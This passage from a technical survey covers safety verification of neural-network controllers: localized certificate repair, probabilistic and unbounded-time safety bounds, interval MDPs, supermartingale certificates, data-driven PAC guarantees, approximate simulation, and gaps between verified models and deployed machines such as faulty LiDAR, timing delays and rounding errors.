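The termination theorem assumes finitely many cells, alternative actions and starting boxes, and a fixed limit on the number of steps. Each repair rules out at least the current controller, so the program cannot keep repairing forever. The theorem also assumes that the constraint solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists, but a solver with a time limit may miss one.

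ReachECO's completeness theorem guarantees that it finds a repair if some controller on the same grid passes the verifier's test from every starting box and the search tries that controller's actions. A repair that works in reality but fails under the over-approximation does not count. The theorem does not guarantee closure, so ReachECO may return a controller certified only up to the step limit.

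Only the cruise control task has a proof of safety for unlimited time. In the other two tasks, the analysis of each run stops when the run reaches the goal, so the proof does not cover what a spacecraft does after docking.

### A new obstacle after deployment

A valid proof can also stop applying because the unsafe set has grown. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, consider a machine that already has a barrier certificate and then encounters a new, lasting obstacle, as might happen in a mine. Their program draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the controller and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it tries up to three repairs:

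1. It reuses an earlier controller and certificate network and recomputes only the certificate's last layer. The barrier conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can find them.
2. If that fails, it adjusts the controller as well and solves the linear program again after each adjustment.
3. If that fails too, it retrains both networks for the box alone.

The linear program checks the conditions only at grid points, so it needs a safety margin. If every state is within a distance η of a grid point, and the checked quantity changes by at most L per unit of distance, a margin of Lη covers the states in between. Setting this margin requires bounds on how quickly the dynamics, the controller and the certificate can change.

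The two certificates also have to fit together. When a run enters the box, it must be on the safe side of the new certificate, and when it leaves, it must be on the safe side of the old one. Lv and colleagues use reachability analysis to find the states where runs cross the border. To guarantee safety over unlimited time, this analysis has to cover every crossing, however late it happens.

The program handled all five obstacles on each of four benchmarks, and average reward fell by 16.2%. Handling the first obstacle took between 50 seconds and 15 minutes, but most later ones took between 11 and 86 seconds because the program could reuse an earlier repair. Retraining everything succeeded for only three of the obstacles. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times comes from those three cases, where the speed-up ranged from 3.5 to 26 times.

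A moving machine can't wait 15 minutes for a new certificate when an obstacle appears in front of it, so it would have to stop or use a fallback controller. Repair is more useful for obstacles that stay, because a guard program has to intervene each time the machine passes them. On one benchmark with three obstacles, repair took 96 seconds in total, while a guard's checks and interventions took 573 seconds over 200 runs.

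### Should a controller change to satisfy a coarse model?

A counterexample may be a false alarm, so a repair based on it may be unnecessary, even though the resulting proof is valid for the repaired controller. If replaying the counterexample produces a real unsafe run, the controller has to change. If the replay shows that it was a false alarm, refining the model is the better first step because it leaves the controller's behaviour unchanged.

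When neither replay nor refinement resolves the failure, whether to change the controller depends on how large the change is and how much reward it loses. Changing 39 of Car2D's 40,000 cells to get a certificate seems reasonable. Giving up 44% of the reward in lane following for an 80-step proof is much harder to justify.

A repair may also have drawbacks that the reward does not measure. The unsafe set in the cruise control problem contains only collisions with the car ahead. A repair that brakes hard where coasting would have been safe passes the proof, but on a real road it could cause a collision with the car behind. The repaired action also applies to every run that enters the cell, including runs from outside the certified starting set, for which the original action may have been safer.

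Before accepting a repair, engineers can compare the old and new controllers in the cells it changes. For Car2D, ordinary test runs help little because they seldom visit some of those cells. Simulations started inside the cells would show whether the original controller ever crashes from there. Such a crash matters only if a real run can reach the simulation's starting state.

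## Random disturbances and models estimated from data

The proofs so far cover every disturbance within fixed bounds, however unlikely. If the bounds have to be wide, such a proof may not exist. Engineers can instead ask how likely a run is to stay safe, but for a run with no end this probability is often zero.

Suppose every step has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, independently of the others. The probability that n steps are all safe is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so the chance of a failure is about 3.5% in the first hour, 58% in the first day and 99.8% in the first week. To keep it below 1% for a year, the risk per step would have to be about 3 in 100 billion. With any constant risk p above zero, the probability of staying safe, (1 − p)ⁿ, tends to zero as n grows.

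A run has a positive chance of staying safe forever only if the risk per step shrinks fast enough that the risks of all the steps add up to a finite number. For example, if the risk starts at one in a million and halves at every step, the total risk is at most two in a million.

### When a run can stay safe for ever

In the toy loop, the next x is 0.5x + w. Suppose the wind w follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, instead of staying within 0.1. A Gaussian has no upper limit, so from every safe state the next gust has some chance of pushing |x| above 1.5. That chance is smallest at x = 0, where it takes a gust of 15 standard deviations, with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁵¹. Every step carries at least this risk, so the run eventually becomes unsafe with probability 1. The same argument works for any bounded safe set.

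"Eventually" may be a long time. At ten steps a second, the average wait in this example is about 2 × 10²⁹ years, but it drops to less than six days if the standard deviation of the gusts is 0.25. The first figure depends on the far tail of the Gaussian curve, which no measurement of real wind could confirm. In that case, a bound over the machine's working life would be more useful than one over unlimited time.

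*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) gives the general rule that the unbounded safety probability is zero when unlimited noise is simply added to the state. A positive probability requires an absorbing set, which is a set that a run, once inside, stays in forever with probability one. According to a theorem in the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), the unbounded safety probability is zero from every state of a closed and bounded safe set exactly when that set contains no absorbing set. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for systems whose controller has not yet been chosen. Lasting safety is therefore possible under unlimited noise if the noise stops affecting safety in some states, as it does once a car has parked.

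*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) connects the chance of staying safe for ever under bounded noise to the invariants of the earlier proofs. It assumes that the update function is continuous and that the disturbances are independent and can come arbitrarily close to any value in the allowed set. Under these assumptions, some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe for ever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, one that no allowed disturbance can push the state out of.

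To see why, suppose no such set exists. Then from every safe state, some sequence of allowed disturbances drives the system out of the safe set. Because the safe set is closed and bounded, there are a number of steps N and a probability p > 0, the same for every safe state, such that a run starting there leaves within N steps with probability at least p. The probability of staying safe for mN steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows.

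A bound on the noise guarantees permanent safety only if it is small enough. In the toy loop, a steady wind can push the state towards twice the wind's strength, so a robust invariant set fits inside [−1.5, 1.5] only if gusts never exceed 0.75. If gusts can reach 0.76, seven of that strength in a row take the car from 0 to 1.508. Seven gusts almost that strong will eventually come in a row, even if this takes years.

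The theorem also suggests a way to compute a bound. One first finds a robust invariant set, then computes a lower bound on the probability that a run reaches it within a given number of steps without becoming unsafe on the way. If this lower bound is 0.98, the run is safe forever with probability at least 0.98, because a run that has entered the set cannot become unsafe.

### Interval Markov decision processes

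Even when failure is certain in the long run, a finite abstract model can bound its probability over a fixed number of steps. Each arrow of the cell model gets a range of probabilities, because the chance of moving to another cell depends on where in the current cell the state is. Suppose the wind in the toy loop is equally likely to take any value from −0.1 to 0.1. From x = 0, at the edge of cell 4, the next state lies in cell 3 with probability 0.5. From x = 0.1 the probability is 0.25, and from 0.2 upwards it is zero. The arrow from cell 4 to cell 3 therefore gets the range 0 to 0.5.

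An interval Markov decision process, or interval MDP, is a finite model with such ranges. Each state offers one or more choices, and each choice has a lower and an upper limit on the probability of every next state. Any probabilities within the limits are allowed if they add up to 1, and they may differ from one visit to the next. Let Vₖ(s) be the largest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For a safe s, V₀(s) is 0 and

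Vₖ(s) = the maximum of Σ p(s′)·Vₖ₋₁(s′) over all choices and all allowed probabilities p.

For example, suppose a car in the centre of its lane drifts to the edge with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03 per step. From the edge it crashes with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise returns to the centre. Starting from the centre, the largest crash probability is 0 within one step, 0.03 · 0.2 = 0.006 within two, and 0.006 + 0.97 · 0.006 ≈ 0.012 within three.

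*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies the simpler version, without ranges, to controllers with faulty actuators. In its experiments, each action has a 0.2 probability of happening twice instead of once. This probability is the same in every state, so the model uses single numbers instead of ranges. The model still includes choices, because the network may pick different actions in different parts of a box of states. The program splits each box into parts with one action each, and the calculation uses the worst part.

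The analysis covered 7 steps for a pendulum and for the cart and pole, with networks with three layers of 64 units. The pendulum model grew from about 160,000 states to about 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting the starting boxes that looked unsafe. Building and solving the models took roughly 50 and 30 minutes. For some parts of the pendulum's starting set, the bound on the failure probability was zero.

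Probability ranges are needed when the controller itself acts at random, as many trained controllers do. A neural network of this kind gives each action a score zⱼ and picks action j with probability e^(zⱼ)/Σ e^(zᵢ), a formula called softmax. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses the big-M encoding to bound each score over a polyhedron of states, and converts these bounds into bounds on the probabilities. If the range for some action is too wide, the program splits the polyhedron. To save time, it can merge a new polyhedron into an earlier one that contains it.

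| Problem | Steps | Shape | Merging | Bound on failure | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouncing ball, large starting set | 20 | rectangles | yes | 63% | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, large starting set | 20 | rectangles | no | 0.6% | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball, large starting set | 20 | octagons | yes | 0% | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | yes | 7.8% | 60 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | no | 3.1% | 152 min |
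| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | yes | 5.7% | 71 min |

The first three rows are for the same problem, so the difference between 63% and zero comes entirely from the abstract model. The horizons are typically the longest the program could finish in three hours.

The cruise control result bounds the probability of failure at 3.1% over 7 steps, but a crash could still be unavoidable by step 9. The car may start 3 metres behind the lead car and 4 metres per second faster, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second squared. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, as in the earlier version of this problem, no controller can prevent a crash by step 9 from that start.

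The printed softmax formula also contains an error. The upper limit on an action's probability should combine the highest score for that action with the lowest scores for the others, but the formula uses 1 minus each of those lowest scores instead. With two actions whose scores are both exactly 0, the true probability of each is 0.5, but the formula gives an upper limit of 0.27. This is presumably a misprint, but if the software uses the same formula, the bounds in the table are not valid.

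### Probabilistic simulation

The bounds carry over to the detailed model by an extension of the simulation argument. Instead of matching one step with another, we match a whole distribution of next states. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* defines a probabilistic simulation relation as a set R of pairs (x, s) that meets a start condition and a label condition much like the earlier ones, together with a new step condition. For a fixed controller, the step condition is:

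for every pair (x, s) in R, we can draw a detailed next state x′ and an abstract next state s′ jointly so that x′ has its true distribution, s′ has a distribution that the abstract model allows, and (x′, s′) is in R with probability 1.

Such a joint draw is called a coupling. In the toy loop, we pair x = 0.1 with cell 4, draw the wind, and take s′ to be the cell that contains the new x′. Then s′ is cell 3 with probability 0.25 and cell 4 with probability 0.75, and both probabilities are within the ranges on the arrows. The relation "x lies in the cell" works whenever the ranges contain the true probabilities for every state of every cell. If the controller has not been chosen yet, each abstract action also needs a matching detailed action, as in alternating simulation.

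Repeating the joint draw at every step produces a detailed run and an abstract run that stay paired. The true probability of staying safe over any horizon is therefore at least the smallest value that the abstract model allows. The same holds for reaching a goal or for any other property of the labels that the logic can express. The abstract model gives only a range for each probability, and that range may be wide.

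An alternative is to give each arrow one approximate probability and bound the error separately. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes*, point out that this error grows in proportion to the number of steps. An error of 0.0001 per step makes the bound useless after 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes at ten steps a second. Ranges avoid this separate error term, but over unlimited time even tiny upper limits can make the bound useless. In the toy loop with bounded wind, the arrows from cells 2 to 5 to "outside" have an upper limit of exactly zero, so the failure probability stays at zero however long the loop runs. If each of those limits were one in a billion, the model would allow a constant risk at every step, and in the worst case the loop would be certain to fail eventually.

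### Supermartingale certificates

A certificate can bound the unbounded failure probability without a grid. A deterministic barrier has to hold for every disturbance, whereas a supermartingale certificate is a function V that must not rise on average:

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x
- V(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x
- E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) for every safe state x, where E is the average over the next disturbance.

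The probability that a run from x₀ ever becomes unsafe is then at most V(x₀). This is a case of Ville's inequality, and the proof is short:

1. Stop each run at its first unsafe state, if it has one, and leave it there.
2. By the third condition, the average of V over all runs never rises, so at any step t it is at most V(x₀).
3. A run that has become unsafe by step t contributes at least 1 to this average, and no run contributes less than 0. The share of unsafe runs is therefore at most V(x₀).
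4. This bound is the same for every t, so it also holds for failure at any time.

Suppose a car's distance from the middle of its lane halves with probability 0.8 at each step, but doubles with probability 0.2 because of a steering fault. A distance above 1.5 is unsafe. Let V(x) = (x/1.5)². At each step, V is multiplied on average by 0.8 · ¼ + 0.2 · 4 = 1, so the third condition just holds. From a distance of 0.1, the chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most (0.1/1.5)² ≈ 0.44%. The exact value is 1/256, or about 0.39%. The guarantee can cover unlimited time because the disturbance shrinks with the distance, which makes the middle of the lane an absorbing point.

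No certificate can give such a bound for the toy loop with Gaussian wind, because the true probability of failure is 1. Methods for a fixed horizon therefore usually relax the third condition to E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) + c, which bounds the probability of failure over N steps by V(x₀) + cN. The bound depends heavily on V. With standard deviation 0.1 and V(x) = (x/1.5)², c must be 0.0044, and the bound exceeds 1 after 225 steps. With V(x) = exp(25x² − 56.25), c is about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵, and the bound for a year starting from x = 0 is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

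For a neural controller, V is often a neural network too. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) builds on reach-avoid supermartingales, which bound the probability of reaching a target region without first entering an unsafe one. It checks a proposed certificate at grid points, where V must fall on average by a margin large enough to cover the states in between. Since V is never negative, it cannot keep falling by a fixed margin forever, so the run must eventually reach the target. Proving safety after that requires an invariant inside the target.

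*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes existing discrete-time methods as mostly limited to low-dimensional systems because they divide the state space, and sometimes the noise, into a grid. Encoding the certificate as a mixed-integer program is an alternative, but the program grows quickly with the size of the network. For continuous-time systems with random noise, the certificate also needs second derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks.

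### Estimating the abstract model from data

Engineers rarely know the probabilities exactly and have to estimate them. If N independent samples of a step contain no failure, the failure probability per step is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For 25,000 samples the limit is 0.00012, which at ten steps a second allows a failure every 14 minutes on average. Confirming that the risk is below one in a million per step would take about 3 million samples without a failure.

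An interval MDP needs such an estimate for every arrow, and all the estimates must be correct at once. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, and divides the permitted error probability equally among the arrows. For 95% confidence in a model with T arrows, each interval may be wrong with probability at most 0.05/T. The errors need not be independent, so all the arrows can share the same 1,000 or 10,000 noise samples.

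Dividing the permitted error among a million arrows raises the limit after N samples without a failure only from 3/N to about 17/N, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the permitted error.

A sample starts from one state, but the ranges have to hold throughout its cell. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions* therefore assumes a known limit on how fast the update function can change. In the toy loop, the difference between two states halves at each step under the same wind. If a sample goes from 0.3 to 0.2, every other state in cell 4 is at most 0.3 from the starting point, so the same wind would take it to somewhere in [0.05, 0.35]. This interval lies inside cell 4, so the sample counts towards both the lower and upper limits on the probability of staying there. A sample that goes from 0.1 to 0.05 gives the interval [−0.15, 0.25], which overlaps cells 3 and 4, so it counts only towards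 their upper limits.

The method's main improvement is to estimate each state variable separately and multiply the results. With κ intervals for each of n variables, the number of limits to store falls by a factor of κⁿ⁻¹/n, which is 6,750 for a robot with four variables and 30 intervals each. Measured memory use fell by a factor of about 24, since both programs store only the entries they need. The noise in different variables must be independent, so the method does not apply if one gust pushes a robot both sideways and forwards.

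The next table compares the older method's lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal with those of the factored method, both at 95% confidence. Sample sizes are per cell-action pair, and the controllers come from the abstract model rather than a trained network.

| System | Cells | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 25,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double integrator | 2,601 | 90.1% → 91.8% | 98.2% → 98.5% | 99.6% → 99.7% |
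| Pendulum | 40,000 | 35.0% → 49.4% | 77.7% → 81.3% | 89.3% → 90.8% |
| Mountain car | 250,000 | 7.4% → 9.4% | 59.4% → 62.6% | 88.8% → 90.2% |
| Unicycle | 125,000 | 0.1% → 26.8% | 56.3% → 76.0% | 86.1% → 92.2% |
| Planar robot | 810,000 | no result → 50.2% | no result → 78.8% | no result → 86.8% |

The bounds rise with more data because the ranges get narrower, while the systems stay the same. The planar robot has 9 actions, so the last column required about 182 billion samples. Each step lasts one second, so a real robot would need about 5,800 years to collect them, and the data has to come from a simulator instead.

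All these tasks end when the system reaches its goal. If the system must instead stay safe forever, such a model gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of success, however much data there is and however safe the system is. A finite sample cannot rule out any transition, so every transition, including those to unsafe cells, gets an upper limit above zero on its probability. On the pendulum's grid, a transition that appears in none of the 25,000 samples would still get a limit of about 0.00086. The calculation has to allow for that risk at every step, so over unlimited time the worst-case probability of failure is one.

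*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions* proves that a model estimated from data alone cannot contain an absorbing set, which here means a set of safe states that the system never leaves. It proposes supplying bounds on the noise from outside the data, which rule out some transitions and so allow the model to contain an absorbing set again. Safety bounds over a fixed horizon do not have this problem, although they get weaker as the horizon grows.

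### Confidence in the model and the probability of a safe run

A guarantee from data involves two probabilities. The confidence 1 − δ applies to data collection, where the probability of sampling data that lead to a false guarantee is at most δ. The probability 1 − ε applies to the runs. If the guarantee is true, a run is safe with at least this probability. Researchers call such results "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

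The method of Wu, Ong and Xue assumes that the update function and the bounds on the disturbance are known, but not the disturbance's distribution. The robust invariant set depends only on that function and those bounds, so this half of the proof needs no samples. The method uses samples only to bound the probability that a run reaches the invariant set safely. With confidence at least 1 − δ, if the program accepts a certificate, runs from the certified states stay safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε.

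The confidence applies to the whole procedure, including the cases in which it accepts nothing. With δ = 0.05, the program could accept false certificates for up to 50 of 1,000 systems that should be rejected. If nearly all the systems it examines should be rejected, most of its acceptances may be wrong.

For a single run on a newly built model, the guarantee is false with probability at most δ, and the run fails despite a true guarantee with probability at most ε, so the total risk of failure is at most δ + ε. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that is 6%. This sum is misleading for a fleet of 1,000 machines with the same controller. If the guarantee is true, we expect at most 10 machines to fail. If it is false, it is false for all of them, so running more machines does not average out the error in the model, and any number of them could fail.

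The same distinction matters for *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, whose largest example has no random noise. In that example, a trained network steers a robot around obstacles to a goal using readings from 24 distance sensors. An encoder compresses the readings and the robot's position from 26 numbers to two. The program learned the encoder from 10,000 samples and used another 30,000 to learn how the two numbers change. It then used 500,000 samples to find where each obstacle and the goal lie in the compressed space.

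The program verified about 48% of the compressed space by volume, averaged over five trials. The stated confidence of at least 99.99% is in the soundness of the abstract model, so it does not mean that one run in 10,000 may crash. If the model is sound, every run from a verified cell reaches the goal safely. Otherwise, every run from some verified cell might crash.

The 99.99% also covers only one source of error, the use of samples to locate the obstacles and the goal. In the formula for the safety margin around the sampled points, the chance that a sample lands within a small distance r of a given point is proportional to r². For samples spread evenly over 26 dimensions, it would be proportional to r²⁶, and no feasible number of samples would be enough. An exponent of 2 is plausible because the robot's position determines its sensor readings, so the real states form a two-dimensional surface.

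The arrows between cells also depend on the assumption that the learned motion is smooth in a precise sense. The paper acknowledges that the true motion in the compressed space is not smooth, because the sensor readings jump when an obstacle comes into view. It handles the jumps by learning a continuous set of possible next states that should include them. If the set leaves out some jumps, an arrow may be missing, and the stated confidence does not account for this.

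## When the guarantee holds for the deployed system

A safety proof about the detailed model also covers the physical machine if everything the machine can do is a run of the model. Mathematics alone cannot establish this, so engineers have to check it with measurements and tests. There are seven conditions:

- the machine starts in the starting set X₀
- it moves as the update function f describes, apart from a disturbance in W
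- its sensor errors stay in D
- it stays safe between control steps, not only at them
- the running code computes the function that the verifier analysed
- the network's weights stay fixed
- the unsafe set contains every state that would do harm.

### Where the run starts

A proof gives no guarantee for a run that begins outside the starting set X₀. For example, CORA's proof for the ARCH competition's cart and pole covers less than 3% of the original starting set by volume.

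A machine can check this condition when the controller takes over. In the toy loop with a sensor error of up to 0.05, the controller should take over only if the reading lies in [−0.95, 0.95], because the true position is then certain to be in [−1, 1].

Some events start a new run even though nobody has restarted the controller. If another car cuts in, the gap suddenly shrinks in a way that the cruise control model does not allow. The proof applies to the new run only if it covers the state right after the cut-in. With the control envelope described earlier, a car closing in at 8 metres per second needs a gap of more than 32 metres. If the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead at that closing speed, no network can prevent a crash with those brakes.

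### How much extra disturbance the toy loop tolerates

Suppose the real toy loop has an extra disturbance r that the model leaves out:

next x = 0.5x + w + r, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and |r| ≤ e.

After one step from any state in [−1, 1], the new state is at most 0.6 + e in absolute value, so the set remains an inductive invariant up to e = 0.4. For larger e the old proof fails, but the loop stays safe up to e = 0.65, where the wind and the extra disturbance together reach the limit of 0.75 found earlier for gusts.

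For e between 0.4 and 0.65, we need another invariant, such as [−1.5, 1.5]. The most direct way to check whether one exists is to enlarge W by e and rerun the verifier.

### Approximate simulation

Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, developed a way to reuse a finished proof when the model is slightly wrong. An ordinary simulation relation requires paired states to have the same labels. Girard and Pappas require them only to be close. In a simplified form, a relation R between machine states z and model states x is an approximate simulation with precision ε if:

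- every starting state of the machine is paired with a starting state of the model
- whenever (z, x) is in R, the distance between z and x is at most ε
- whenever (z, x) is in R and z → z′, there is a model step x → x′ with (z′, x′) in R.

The step-by-step argument for ordinary simulation then gives every run of the machine a model run that stays within ε of it forever. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) states the consequence for the reach sets as

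Reach(machine) ⊆ N(Reach(model), ε),

where N(Y, ε) contains all points within ε of the set Y. So if we enlarge the unsafe set by ε and prove that the model never enters the enlarged set, the machine never enters the original one.

In the toy loop, we pair z with x whenever they differ by at most ε, and give the model the same wind w as the machine. After one step, z and x differ by at most 0.5ε + e. This is no more than ε if ε is at least 2e, so we choose ε = 2e. The model stays in [−1, 1], so the machine stays within 1 + 2e of the middle. This proves that the machine is safe for e up to 0.25.

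The limit is lower than 0.4 or 0.65 because the method adds the largest error to the largest model state, and these cannot occur together. The model state can be 1 only at the start, when the error is zero. After t steps, the model state is at most 0.2 + 0.8/2ᵗ and the error is at most 2e(1 − 1/2ᵗ). The sum of these two bounds stays within 1.5 at every step for e up to 0.65, which is the true limit.

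A margin that is too wide can make the problem unsolvable. *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (2019) uses a measured distance between the model and the system to enlarge the set of states to avoid and shrink the set of states to stay in. According to the paper, this stricter requirement may leave very few environments in which a provably safe controller can be found.

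Error bounds add up along a chain of models. If a car stays within 0.1 of a detailed model, and that model stays within 0.05 of a simpler one, the car stays within 0.15 of the simpler one. Engineers can therefore measure the detailed model's error and separately calculate the error from simplifying it.

### Why a small error per step is not enough

A margin of a few millimetres may not be enough, even if the model is measured to be accurate to 0.001 metres at every step. If the controller always outputs 0, as in the earlier drifting loop, errors of 0.001 metres per step can add up until they exceed any fixed margin.

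In the toy loop, the margin of 2e works because each step halves the old error before adding a new one. More generally, suppose one step multiplies the distance between two runs by at most L. The precision ε must then satisfy Lε + e ≤ ε. If L is less than 1, the smallest solution is

ε = e/(1 − L).

For L = 0.5 this is 2e, but for L = 0.99 it is 100e. If L is 1 or more, no ε works when e is above zero.

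The contraction certificates described earlier can supply an L below 1. Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, treat linear systems with bounded disturbances, a class that includes the toy loop. They describe the relations with functions similar to Lyapunov functions, such as |z − x| for the toy loop. Girard, in *Symbolic Control of δ-GAS Systems*, builds finite models of systems whose runs approach one another, which he calls "incrementally stable".

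A controller that picks from a short list of actions often fails this test. Near a decision boundary, two cars with slightly different gaps may receive opposite commands. If one accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and the other brakes at the same rate, their speeds differ by 0.2 metres per second after a tenth of a second. For such controllers, it is better to enlarge W by e and repeat the proof, because an invariant only requires every run to stay inside a set, even if the runs move apart.

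### Conformance testing

To find a value for e, engineers can run the machine and compare each step with the model's prediction. This is a form of conformance testing. In the toy loop, with readings yₜ = xₜ + dₜ, the difference between the measured and predicted positions is

yₜ₊₁ − (yₜ + uₜ) = wₜ + dₜ₊₁ − dₜ.

If the wind stays within 0.1 and the sensor errors within 0.05, this residual is at most 0.2 in absolute value, so a single larger residual shows that the model is wrong. The model can also be wrong when the residual is smaller. For example, a gust of 0.25 exceeds the wind bound but produces a residual of only 0.15 if the sensor error is +0.05 at one reading and −0.05 at the next.

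But if the sensor bound holds and no residual exceeds 0.2, the wind never exceeded 0.3 during the test. Sensor error can add another 0.025 to the next position through the controller, so one step from [−1, 1] leads to at most 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.025 = 0.825. This is still inside [−1, 1], so the invariant holds for any wind and sensor error that the test could have missed in the recorded steps.

The test gives no such limit for later steps. As with models built from data, even a long record without a violation leaves some probability of one. The record must also include the conditions that matter, such as worn tyres and wet roads, because a year of data from dry roads provides little evidence about braking in the rain.

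An assumption about the environment can also be too narrow. One example is the level-flight assumption for the collision avoidance networks that Teuber and colleagues analysed. Earlier researchers had proved and disproved the correctness of such networks in special cases. A certificate for such a network is of little use unless it states which intruder aircraft it covers.

### Safety between control steps

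A discrete model describes the machine only at the moments when the controller acts. Suppose a car is 0.1 metres behind the lead car and closing in at 5 metres per second. Its brakes are extremely strong, as in the ReachECO example, and decelerate it at 100 metres per second squared. After a tenth of a second the gap is 0.1 metres again and the car is falling back at 5 metres per second. The state is safe at both steps of the model, but between them the gap would have to reach −0.025 metres, so the cars have collided.

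One remedy is to compute reach sets for the continuous motion. A cruder one is to enlarge the unsafe set by a margin. If the gap never changes faster than v and the steps are h seconds apart, the gap is always within vh/2 of its value at the nearest step, so a margin of vh/2 is enough. Here that margin would be 0.25 metres, and the proof would correctly fail.

The steps may also come late, for example if another program is using the processor. The cruise control envelope allows a car closing in at 8 metres per second to accelerate if the gap exceeds 33.61 metres, provided that the next decision comes a tenth of a second later. If the car accelerates at a gap of 33.7 metres and the next decision comes three tenths of a second later, the gap will have shrunk to about 31.3 metres and the closing speed will have risen to 8.3 metres per second. At that speed the car needs more than 34.4 metres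 to brake in time, so it can no longer avoid a crash.

Teuber and colleagues' cruise control model contains a clock and allows any delay up to a limit T. A proof for such a model covers irregular timing, as long as the controller acts at least every T seconds. Engineers can measure the delays under heavy load and add a watchdog, a separate timer that triggers a fallback action when the controller misses its deadline.

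### Sensors that err more than the model allows

The clearest example of a verified controller failing in deployment is a small racing car. Ivanov and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer the car using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. They verified the networks in a model and then drove the real car. It stayed safe in about 90% of runs when all reflective surfaces were covered, and faulty LiDAR readings caused the crashes in the other runs. The car crashed more often with the surfaces uncovered.

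*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that beams reflected from metal made the surroundings appear to have gaps. A small bound on the sensor error does not cover readings in which a wall is missing. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the unsafe behaviour by putting the same fault patterns into their simulator, so the cause was the assumption about the sensor. They could not train a controller that coped with these faults.

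A wider error bound would have been more realistic, but even a small one sharply reduced the number of proofs for cruise control.

For controllers that use cameras, one approach separates state estimation from control. The proof assumes a limit on the estimation error, called a perception contract, and a separate test checks whether the vision system stays within it. In the toy loop, an error d in the estimated position shifts the next position by 0.5d, so the invariant [−1, 1] holds if the estimate is never off by more than 0.8. The proof stays simple because the limit doesn't involve pixels, but nobody can test the limit on every possible image.

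### Testing a vision system in new surroundings

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use probabilities instead of a fixed limit. They assume that the controller and the dynamics are known and that the errors of the vision system are not. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect position estimates in each cell of a grid and build an interval MDP from them. With confidence 1 − α, its ranges contain the true probabilities.
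2. Compute a lower bound 1 − β on the probability that a run succeeds.
3. Collect estimates in the new surroundings and calculate the probability 1 − γ that the new error distribution also lies within the ranges.

The third step is Bayesian. It starts by treating all error distributions in a cell as equally likely, then updates this belief with the new data. The program then draws many distributions from the updated belief and counts how many lie within the ranges. The intended guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, a run in the new surroundings succeeds with probability at least 1 − β.

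In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barricade. The bound on the probability of success ranged from 69% to 84% across ten starting points. The confidence 1 − γ was between 65% and 78% in four tests in the original surroundings, and zero in ten tests with biased estimates.

These ten tests were easy, since even the mildest bias cut the success rate to about 50%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because these could not be classified conclusively as inside or outside the model. The experiment therefore does not show whether the method detects a moderate change, such as light rain.

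The reported confidence is also the median over the cells, so half of them may have lower confidence. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with little data made the minimum unreliable. The median can serve as a warning that the surroundings have changed, but it is not the confidence that the guarantee holds, which requires the new distribution to fit in every cell at once. If the confidence were 78% in each of the experiment's 576 cells, and the beliefs about the cells were independent, the confidence that it fits in all of them would be about 10⁻⁶².

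The abstract model may have missing arrows too. The printed algorithm uses only a cell's corners to calculate where the cell can lead, and a neural controller may act differently in the middle of the cell. Peper and colleagues report that the model covered all the real runs they examined, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that it covers every possible run.

Their second experiment uses the mountain car, with a network that estimates the car's position from noisy images. They report a success bound of 99.91% from two starting states in which the car is close to the goal and moving fast towards it. Under the standard equations for this task, the car reaches the goal from either state within four steps even if it pushes the wrong way every time, so these two results hardly depend on the images.

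### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed controller calculates with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, about seven in the 32-bit format. In that format, calculating from left to right, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same terms in a different order can therefore produce slightly different actions from the same network.

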